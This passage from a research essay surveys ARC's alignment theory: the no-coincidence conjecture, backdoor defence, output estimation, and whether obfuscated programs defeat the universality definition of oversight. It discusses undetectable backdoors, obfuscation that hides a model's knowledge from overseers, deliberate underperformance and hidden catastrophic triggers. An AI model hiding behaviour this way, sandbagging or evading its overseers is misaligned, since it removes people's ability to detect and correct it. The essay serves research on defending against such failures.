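ARC's researchers believe that a network's surprising behaviour always has a reason, an idea they take from mathematics. Nobody has proved that each digit appears equally often in π, but mathematicians believe it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers suggests that they believe it because an excess of one digit would be an outrageous coincidence, and that such coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. The reason could be an informal argument that makes the pattern unsurprising, and doesn't have to be a proof.

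ARC formulated a version of this principle for computations in 2023, and Eric Neyman presented it in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). This version concerns reversible circuits, which never turn two different inputs into the same output. Each input and output has 3n bits. A circuit has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros.

Take n = 20. About a trillion inputs (2^40) end in 20 zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs as if at random, each of these has about one chance in a million of producing an output that also ends in 20 zeros. One would expect about a million such outputs. The chance of getting none is roughly

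(1 − 2^−20)^(2^40) ≈ e^(−2^20) ≈ 10^−455,000.

There are far too few circuits to expect even one to have property P by chance. Neyman suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates, where each gate performs one of 40,320 operations on three bits. For n = 20, that gives fewer than 10^70,000 circuits, even counting every way of wiring them.

But some circuits do have it. A circuit that flips every bit turns 20 final zeros into 20 final ones, and its structure makes the reason obvious. The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has some structure that a short hint can point out. More exactly, there is a fast checking program, V, that receives a circuit and a hint, such that:

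- for every circuit with property P, some short hint makes V accept
- for 99% of random circuits, no hint makes V accept.

"Fast" and "short" mean that the running time and the hint's length grow only polynomially with the size of the circuit.

The hint is like a certificate, but it doesn't have to prove that the circuit has property P. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n. It has about a 37% chance of having property P, and it may have no further structure that shows whether it does. V can accept all circuits of this kind because they are so rare among random circuits.

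If V had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Roughly, this equality would mean that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short certificate that it has none. Most complexity theorists, and ARC, think the equality is false. The 99% figure makes the conjecture much weaker.

In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, an ARC researcher reported experiments in which randomly chosen small circuits with property P had very obvious structure that explained the property. This is some evidence for the conjecture, but it leaves open whether large circuits with property P also have structure that explains it. The same researcher said that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

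One commenter objected that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than "we checked". For example, a simple program might stop after exactly 100 steps for no further reason. ARC replied that such facts aren't surprising enough to need an explanation. Ten bits can specify 1,024 programs, and if each has a 1% chance of doing something odd, about ten of them will do it by chance. Property P is different because it is so improbable that, even among all the circuits, none would be expected to have it by chance. This reply answers the example, but it assumes that random circuits behave like random rearrangements of their inputs, which is unproved.

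The conjecture matters to ARC because a trained network also has a very surprising property, namely that it makes far fewer errors than a random network. Neyman says that if the conjecture is false, ARC may lose faith that neural networks are explainable, in its sense of the word, and change its research direction. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) brings the question closer to machine learning. It proposes certain wide neural networks as a setting for the conjecture because their outputs are nearly independent.

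### A hint that exists and a hint that someone can find

A cryptographic counterexample to the conjecture would be a supply of circuits that have property P but that no fast checker can tell from random ones, whatever hint it is given. Ordinary cryptography doesn't seem to provide this, because its secrets can serve as hints. Suppose someone uses a secret key to disguise the bit-flipping circuit beyond recognition. The key and the original circuit form a short hint, since V can repeat the disguising and check that the result matches. A counterexample would need circuits whose maker couldn't give a short explanation of why they have P.

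If the conjecture is true, a hint exists, but an overseer still has to find it. ARC has argued that, with a formal definition of explanation and a way to check one, finding explanations becomes a search with an easily computed objective. Finding a hash preimage is also such a search, so an easily computed objective doesn't guarantee that the search is feasible.

Most cryptographers believe that a strong form of obfuscation, called indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible. It rewrites programs so that, if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody can feasibly tell which one a rewritten version came from. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account of the organisation's plans, concludes that if someone could obfuscate a network's weights like this, the usual methods of analysing a finished network would be hopeless in the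 worst case.

ARC proposes watching the network during training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) turns this into a conjecture: for every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that takes about as long to run, receives the same random choices and produces an explanation of the finished network. If the two took equally long, explaining a network would double the total computing time. Like Christiano's proposal to apply universality to a whole selection process, this gives the overseer the history of the process as well as its result.

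### Which functions can an overseer defend?

Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Mark Xu studied a more limited task in ARC's 2024 paper *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker changes a function's output on one randomly chosen input and leaves it the same on almost all others. The defender receives a function that may contain such a change and has to recognise the chosen input when it arrives. A class of functions is defendable if the defender can succeed with high enough probability.

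"Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" proves that if a fast algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, a fast algorithm can also detect inputs that trigger a hidden change to a function in that class. Roughly, the defender runs the suspect function on random inputs and trains a replacement on the results. Suppose the change affects one input in a billion and the defender uses 10,000 examples. The chance that at least one example reveals the change is about one in 100,000, so the replacement will almost certainly learn the original behaviour. If the two functions give different outputs for an input, that input is suspect.

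This defence doesn't require the defender to understand either function, but it won't expose a fault that affects many inputs, because the replacement would learn the fault too.

Defence is sometimes easier than learning, and the paper gives polynomial-size decision trees as an example. But no fast defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. If computation is unlimited, whether a class can be defended depends essentially on its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way.

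Large neural networks can imitate any circuit of a suitable size, so the negative result rules out a fast defence that works for every possible setting of the weights. A defence could still exist for the networks that ordinary training produces. The replacement method might work on them if a second training run can reproduce their behaviour from examples.

### Estimating a network's output from its weights

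ARC doesn't expect people to understand its explanations, which could be as large as the networks they describe, so it needs another way to judge them. Its current test is whether an explanation helps an algorithm estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would, for the same amount of computation. The matching sampling principle is ARC's name for the conjecture that explanations that pass this test always exist.

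The simplest case is a single artificial neuron. Suppose it adds 3 times one input to 4 times another, then outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The inputs are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The total then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the neuron's average output is

5 ÷ √(2π) ≈ 1.995.

This calculation uses only the weights, 3 and 4. Estimating the average by sampling would take about 85,000 random inputs to get a typical error of 0.01.

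In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of calculation to networks with several layers and random weights. After the first layer, the values no longer follow a normal distribution, so the method tracks statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure departures from a normal distribution. The algorithm estimates each layer's cumulants, up to some maximum order, from the estimates for the previous layer, without running any input through the network.

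For a network with n neurons in each layer and a fixed number of layers, the best version of the method reaches a typical error of ε in time proportional to n/ε², while sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved this for polynomial activation functions (the operations the neurons apply to their totals) and for small enough ε. They also tested the method on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and a standard non-polynomial activation function. It beat sampling at amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of over 100.

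The advantage was greater for rare events. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), the method sometimes estimated a probability to within 30% when a sampler using similar compute would have had only about a 1% chance of seeing the event once. This matters for oversight because the worst behaviour may never appear in tests. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a model that acts catastrophically when it encounters the factors of RSA-2048. Nobody can produce that input, but ARC wants to be able to train the behaviour away.

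Estimation is linked to explanation because the estimate has to follow from the network's structure. Suppose an algorithm has found no reason for the average output to differ from 0, and it runs the network on 100 of the 2^n possible inputs. The output is 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average at 1, assuming that the other inputs also give 1. ARC's kind of estimator would give 100/2^n, because it has found no reason for the other inputs to behave the same way. If the output really is always 1, ARC believes that a short explanation exists, and the estimator should change its estimate when given it.

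Some facts about a network may have no explanation beyond a count of cases. ARC imagines a circuit with 100 input bits in which only the first ten affect the output, and which happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation should include the fact that only ten bits matter. The estimator can then calculate the 49% by trying all the combinations.

Wu and colleagues' method doesn't yet work for trained networks in general, because training can make particular higher-order cumulants important and the algorithm would need advice about which ones to track. ARC compares the problem to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the missing inductive step is a way to update the advice each time training changes the weights.

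One idea is to use a compressed description of the weights as the advice. ARC doesn't think this works as it stands, because a network could start by applying a one-way function to its own weights. The useful description may then be of the function's output, and an overseer who compressed only the weights could miss it.

### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theoretical research from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become sceptical of its plans. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he doubts that all of a network's behaviour has the kind of explanation ARC wants. GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because those words appeared together in its training data. The full reason involves American history, which isn't in the network. ARC therefore has to accept some facts as given, much as an overseer has to accept a memorised date. But if it also accepted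 "the model behaves well when asked to" as a fact about the data, the explanation would be useless for detecting deception.

A second difficulty is deciding how far to explain the facts a network uses. Suppose a network has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has learned no theory that connects them. Deriving both from gravity would seem to explain them better, but finding that explanation could mean rediscovering Newton's work, which could take an amount of compute unrelated to the amount used in training. ARC would have to limit the search to what the network "understands", and Matolcsi isn't sure this makes sense.

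He also questions whether every mathematical truth has a simple reason. Hadamard's conjecture says that for every multiple of four, there is a square table of that size, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but Matolcsi and his colleagues couldn't find a simple argument for it. He puts the chance that ARC's full plan will work at about zero, and says people at ARC usually put it at 10% to 20%.

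In 2026, an ARC researcher replied in the comments on Matolcsi's post that the plan had changed. ARC now intends to take only facts about the training data as given, and to explain everything that follows from them by computation. For example, it should be possible to predict how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen, and to do so more accurately than by playing out a set of games. A method that prioritises simple facts could assume that "Obama" follows "Barack" in the data, but would not assume that "this model always behaves well", because that claim is about as complicated as the model.

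The researcher also said that ARC no longer has to choose which behaviours to explain. It wants one explanation, about as long as the network itself, that helps answer typical questions about the network. The estimator would work out any unstructured details separately, using more computation. This target is clearer than the one Matolcsi criticised but also more ambitious, and ARC has not shown that it can reach it.

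### Evidence from networks that people have trained

The theorems about learning and defence concern functions deliberately chosen to make the task hard, usually with a random secret key. They don't give the probability that an ordinary training run will produce a similar function. There is also no clear example of an ordinary trained network whose behaviour has a reason that nobody could feasibly find. Researchers often fail to explain networks, but that could be because their methods are poor.

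There is a little encouraging evidence from real models. *Low probability estimation*, a talk from October 2025, reports that methods using a model's internals estimate the probability of rare outputs better than simple sampling does. The models tested were transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but they had only one to four layers, which is tiny by current standards. A good estimate of one probability is also much less than a full explanation.

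In 2025 ARC was also working on networks with two layers of weights, where gradient descent trains only the second layer. *Competing with sampling* reports substantial progress but no complete solution. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

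ARC's original idea for detecting camera tampering was to notice when a good prediction has an unusual mechanism. ARC has mostly set this idea aside, and according to the same account, nobody has managed to state it as a precise mathematical conjecture.

Training could also make a network harder to explain without anyone intending it, as with the agent that lost reward whenever the explainer succeeded. Nobody knows how hard to explain a network could become this way. Strong obfuscation requires elaborate programs, which gradient descent may be unable to reach in small steps, but much weaker obfuscation might defeat the tools overseers now have.

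## Do these cases defeat universality-style definitions?

Christiano's definition of universality requires A[C] to dominate every computation C, including programs written specially to defeat it. The definition therefore doesn't depend on whether ordinary training produces networks whose reasons an overseer couldn't find, which is unknown. A single C that A[C] doesn't dominate would show that A isn't universal, and some obvious candidates come from cryptography.

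### A cheap program with one hard fact

Suppose someone picks two 1,024-bit primes, multiplies them to get N, and writes a program C that stores the primes and answers questions about them. Everyone knows that N is the product of two primes, but only C has them. When someone asks whether the smaller prime leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, C looks up the answer in, say, 1,000 steps.

An overseer allowed three times as many steps as C gets 3,000. If the work of factoring grows from RSA-250 as the usual heuristic predicts, factoring N takes about 5 × 10^31 processor cycles. A can therefore do no better than 50%, and the judge, who can check C's factor, sides with C, as with 8,051.

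If factoring is as hard as it seems, no fixed multiple or power of C's budget is enough for A to factor every N. For this N, A would need about 5 × 10^28 times C's budget. If the length of N is doubled, C needs at most a few times as many steps, but factoring takes nearly a trillion times as many.

C doesn't have to be clever, and a programmer could write it in a few lines. The charge against the definition is that such a program has beliefs that no overseer of similar size can match, so no family of overseers can be universal. (This form of the charge is this reference's own, and so are the replies to it, apart from the parts that come from Christiano.)

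### Letting the overseer read the program

The objection is correct for an overseer with a limited budget and no access to C. But Christiano's practical version of universality gives A the computation as a hint. If C stores the primes openly, A can copy them, multiply them and compare the result with N.

This fits within A's budget. On a 64-bit processor each prime fills 16 words of memory, so multiplying them takes 16 × 16 = 256 word multiplications, plus some additions. A doesn't need to test whether the factors are prime, which would take hundreds of thousands of steps, because everyone already knows that N has exactly two prime factors.

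A simpler C could cause trouble, however. A program that only reads the last two bits of the smaller prime might take ten steps, and A couldn't multiply the primes in thirty steps. The reply works only if the measure of C's complexity counts the length of its code as well as its running time. That seems reasonable, since anyone who wants to understand a program has to read it.

### Supplying the fact as advice

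In the idealised version, A can't read C but has the help of a perfect optimiser. In the version with advice strings from *Towards formalizing universality*, the optimiser supplies the primes, because whoever scores the advice can confirm them by multiplying. A then gives the same answer as C.

Christiano says in a comment that one of his targets is for HCH with advice and a budget of kn to dominate HCH with no advice and a budget of n. But a program that stores two primes in effect already contains 2,048 bits of advice, so A needs at least as much. The post allows for this by letting the advice be about as long as C's description.

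That limit may be too tight for facts that C works out while it runs. ARC gives the example of the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on and off according to simple rules. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to describe, but explaining a regularity in the game might require a particular pattern of 250 cells, which wouldn't fit in 200 bits of advice. ARC answers that the pattern can cause a noticeable regularity only if it often appears by chance. A search that uses as much computation as the game itself should then find it, and A could run that search within its ordinary budget, without advice.

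A perfect optimiser is less useful when nobody can recognise the right answer. If the question is when the village bridge opened, the optimiser can propose any of 36,500 dates. It will find the highest-scoring one, but without evidence about the bridge, there is no basis for scoring 14 May 1887 above 15 May. Perfect optimisation can replace the work of finding a certificate, but it can't recover lost evidence, such as a letter that has burned.

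### Facts that nobody can check

The bridge may not be a counterexample even for an overseer with no access to C. Suppose C is a short program that prints "14 May 1887", and the judge knows nothing about the bridge or the programmer. The judge has little reason to think that C contains the right date. Learning C's answer therefore barely changes the judge's estimate, and gives the judge no reason to prefer C to an A that gives every date the same probability. This follows from Christiano's point that a judge may treat a hard-coded answer as a wild guess, even if it happens to be right.

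The reply depends on the judge not knowing how reliable C is, which the definition doesn't guarantee. The judge can learn any "nice" property of C's beliefs, and that could include C's beliefs about other bridges. Suppose the judge knows when 20 of them opened and learns that C has all 20 dates right. With 36,500 possibilities for each date, the chance of guessing all 20 is about 10^-91. The judge should conclude that C draws on a good source, and might give 14 May a probability of 90%.

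An A that can't read C still gives 14 May one chance in 36,500, so it fails. Perfect optimisation doesn't help, because the optimiser can't identify the right date. If A can read C, it can reach the same 90%. Universality already requires A to know whatever the judge knows, including the 20 dates, so A can compare them with C's and see that they all match.

So a fact without a certificate is harmless to the definition only if the judge has no other reason to trust C. Access to C is therefore more important than the example of the factors suggests, since the idealised version could do without it there.

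### Counting the history as part of the computation

A judge may also trust a fact because of the work that produced it. For example, a program might print "won in 243" for a chess position. On its own, this could be a guess. It deserves trust if the judge knows that the programmer copied it from a complete endgame table, but an overseer limited to three thousand steps can't rebuild the table to check the claim.

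Christiano handles programs selected for a lucky guess by applying universality to the whole process, and this works for stored results too. If the judge's trust comes from the search, the search belongs in C, and A's budget grows with it. The ending has about 100 billion positions. If the search spent 100 steps on each, it took 10^13 steps, and A gets 3 × 10^13, which is enough to rebuild the table.

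The argument covers training too, since a C that includes the training run also includes the letter about the bridge. It also covers programs that someone designed by reasoning and hardly tested. Christiano imagines a process f that designs a new reasoning method g. Outsiders trust g because they trust f and f trusts g. If A dominates f, A knows f's reasons for trusting g and can start from them when it tries to dominate g.

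Christiano considered restricting the definition to cases where C searches for a program that works well and then runs it on a new case. He kept the general version because selection can also happen inside a larger computation. In a large enough group of people, for example, ideas compete, and the ones that survive might amount to a system with beliefs of its own. He also saw no easy way to simplify the definition by adding the restriction.

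Widening C doesn't help with certified facts. The judge trusts the primes because they multiply to N, and would trust them just as much if they were stolen or guessed. Christiano makes a related point about an automated mathematician that searches for proofs and keeps those that pass a proof checker. He wouldn't need to see its past successes to trust its results, because the proofs have passed the checker.

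Even if C included the programmer's work, A's budget would hardly grow. Picking two 1,024-bit primes takes an ordinary computer about a second, so A would get about three seconds. An overseer with a limited budget can therefore match C only by reading the fact from C or from the process that created it.

### Programs that nobody can read

Program obfuscation, which makes code unreadable without changing what it does, is meant to prevent this. Cryptographers have studied several precise definitions of that goal.

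The strongest version of obfuscation requires that the rewritten code reveal only what someone could learn by running the program on inputs of their choice. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six co-authors proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Roughly, their proof considers a program that stores two long random strings, α and β, and a secret.

- If it receives α, it returns β.
- If it receives another program, it runs that program on α, and prints the secret if the result is β.

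Someone who can only send inputs has practically no chance of guessing α, or of writing a program that turns α into β. But anyone who has the code, however scrambled, can give the program a copy of itself. The copy turns α into β, so the original prints the secret.

This rules out a perfect obfuscator for all programs, but it may still be possible to disguise many individual programs. The proof doesn't apply to indistinguishability obfuscation, which hides only which of two equivalent programs was the original. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to construct it from assumptions that cryptographers had already studied and considered plausible. Those assumptions are still unproven, so the security of the construction is too.

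Indistinguishability obfuscation doesn't guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden. If C contains the factors of N and prints them on request, obfuscation can't hide them. But if C only outputs whether a given number is a square modulo N, obfuscation might hide the factors, because nobody knows how to use such answers to factor N efficiently.

A can still run this C and repeat any of its answers, but C never answers the original question about the remainder of the smaller prime. Including a copy of C inside A doesn't give A the factors either, because A's beliefs are only what A itself reports. If some reasonable procedure ascribes the factors to C, the judge will side with C and A will fail again.

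The difficulty also arises in trained models, not only in ordinary code that someone has scrambled. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that, for some training methods, a dishonest trainer can plant behaviour that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the model and its training data.

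### Does a program know what nobody can extract?

One possible defence starts from cryptographers' own account of knowledge, on which a program knows a secret only if an efficient extractor can recover it. Anyone who uses the obfuscated program as a counterexample then faces a dilemma:

- If an efficient extractor can recover the factors from C, A can run it.
- If no efficient extractor can, then the person who ascribes the factors to C is doing the hard work of recovering them, and Christiano's proviso excludes that reading.

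In neither case would A lack anything it was supposed to know.

But it isn't enough for an extractor to exist, because for any particular N there is a very fast program that has both factors written into it and prints them without looking at C. Cryptographers rule out such trivial extractors by requiring a single procedure that works for every program that passes the test. A also needs a procedure like that, and has to be able to find it.

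A also needs enough compute to run the extractor. Cryptographers call a procedure efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, but an extractor that is efficient in this sense can still be too slow for A. If C takes a million steps and the extractor's running time grows as the cube of that number, the extractor needs about 10^18 steps, while A can take only three million.

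ARC has hoped to find explanations of networks by searching for them in parallel with training. If an explanation has no more parameters than the network, an exhaustive search should find it at least as quickly as a similar search would find the network. This argument doesn't apply to the obfuscated C, because the programmer wrote C in seconds and an exhaustive search might never find it. So A can't rely on a search that takes about as much work as writing C did.

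In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives less than even odds that, even for trained networks, explaining an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. He thinks it much more likely that a good explanation exists.

*Towards formalizing universality* doesn't require ascription procedures to be efficient, because nobody has to run them. So the lack of an efficient extractor doesn't show that there is no reasonable ascription. The other half of the dilemma assumes that it does. Christiano excludes procedures that do the hard computation themselves, but a slow procedure doesn't necessarily do that.

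One could make the proviso more exact by comparing how much work the interpreter would need with C and without it. A program that prints every whole number saves the interpreter no work, and neither does a Fermat test on 8,051. But if factoring N directly takes 2^112 steps and undoing the obfuscation takes 2^80, C makes the interpreter's work 2^32 (about four billion) times smaller, so it seems fair to credit C with the factors. A still fails, because 2^80 steps is far beyond its budget.

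Oddly, under this comparison, C can count as knowing less because its knowledge is better hidden. If a better obfuscator raised the number of steps needed to undo the disguise to 2^120, C would no longer save the interpreter any work, and the proviso would exclude the factors, even though C would behave exactly as before.

The programmer may also have kept the random key used to scramble the code. If the key lets them recover the original code, they can read the factors with little computation. The key doesn't supply the factors, because the programmer chose it without reference to N. It's hard to see why a reading that is reasonable for the programmer would be unreasonable just because A lacks the key.

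The definition could allow only ascription procedures that A can find and has the resources to run. That would remove the counterexample, but it would also make universality much less demanding. A would have to match only the beliefs that its own inspection methods could discover, so an overseer with poor methods would face an easier test.

### What it costs to leave such facts out

Suppose the definition excludes the factors, but C can still use them to decrypt the key owner's messages as well as to answer questions about squares. A has no belief about which messages C can read or what C might do with them.

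Christiano wanted universality to rule out this kind of surprise. He explains in the comments under his post that C should have no expected advantage over A in finding an attack. If C were planning something that A couldn't detect, that should not be evidence that anything bad was about to happen. He considers this much stronger than a guarantee that A fails with some fixed probability.

Suppose we apply this guarantee to 1,000 obfuscated programs, ten of which contain the factors and will misuse them. Neither A nor the judge can tell which ten, so both give each program a 1% chance of causing harm. If the definition allows the factors as beliefs, the judge can learn which programs have them and will become almost certain that those ten are dangerous. A's estimate stays at 1%, so A fails. If the definition excludes the factors, the judge can't learn this and still agrees with A. A then satisfies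 the definition, although the ten programs cause the same harm as before.

Christiano warns, in discussing camera tampering, that whether something counts as a failure shouldn't depend on a word as vague as "knowledge". That warning applies here too, because C may be unsafe to run even if someone has good reasons not to say that it knows the factors.

It may still be reasonable to exclude these cases. If no overseer can recover a fact, every overseer fails a definition that requires it. It may be better to set a standard that some overseers can meet and deal with unreadable programs separately. An overseer can often tell that it doesn't understand a piece of code and refuse to run it, though this means losing some useful programs. That precaution doesn't cover hidden behaviour in a model that looks normal.

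Access to a program's history may help more. If C includes the process that wrote the obfuscated code, A can read the primes before the process scrambles them. The Alignment Research Center's plan to record a network's structure as it forms during training relies on the same idea. But an overseer often receives a finished program from someone else, and Christiano's definition applies to that program alone as well as to the process that made it.

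Another option is to estimate what will happen if C runs, instead of asking what C knows. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes how this might work for a chess program that sometimes plays badly on purpose. ARC's estimator would give a lower probability of winning in the games where the program does this, without ever reporting that the bad play was deliberate, because a good explanation of the program's play has to include whatever makes it win or lose.

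For a more dangerous system, one could estimate the probability that an investigation would find something badly wrong. Christiano acknowledges that this would miss a takeover that no investigation could reveal. The approach avoids arguments about the word "knowledge", but the estimator still has to find the structure responsible for the outcome. If C's factors are hidden in obfuscated code, the estimator may be no more able to find them than A was.

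The cases therefore defeat only some versions of universality. Openly stored facts that can be checked, such as factors, defeat only an overseer that has neither access to C nor a perfect optimiser. A date from a program with an excellent record also defeats an overseer that has the optimiser but can't read C. Obfuscated facts are a serious problem for Christiano's practical version if obfuscation can hide them and a reading of C can be reasonable without being efficient. In the table, "holds" means that the case gives no counterexample, not that anyone has proved A universal.

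| Case | Version of the definition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Factors or a preimage, stored openly | A has a limited budget and can't read C | Fails |
| Factors or a preimage, stored openly | A has a limited budget and can read C | Holds, if A's budget also grows with the length of C's code |
| Factors or a preimage, stored openly | A can't read C, but a perfect optimiser supplies advice | Holds |
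| A date from a program the judge has no reason to trust | A may or may not be able to read C | Holds, if the judge doesn't already know the date |
| A date from a program with an excellent record | A can't read C, but a perfect optimiser supplies advice | Fails |
| A date from a program with an excellent record | A can read C | Holds, if A can find the date and the record |
| "Won in 243", which the judge trusts because of the search | C includes the search | Holds, because A can repeat the search |
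| A Fermat test on a number whose factors nobody has | Readings that do the hard work don't count | Holds, because C has no factors for A to match |
| Factors hidden in obfuscated code | A can read C, and inefficient readings count | Fails, if the obfuscation works |
| Factors hidden in obfuscated code | Only readings that A can carry out count | Holds, but C can still use the factors |
| Factors hidden in obfuscated code | C includes the process that wrote the code | Holds, if A can read that process |
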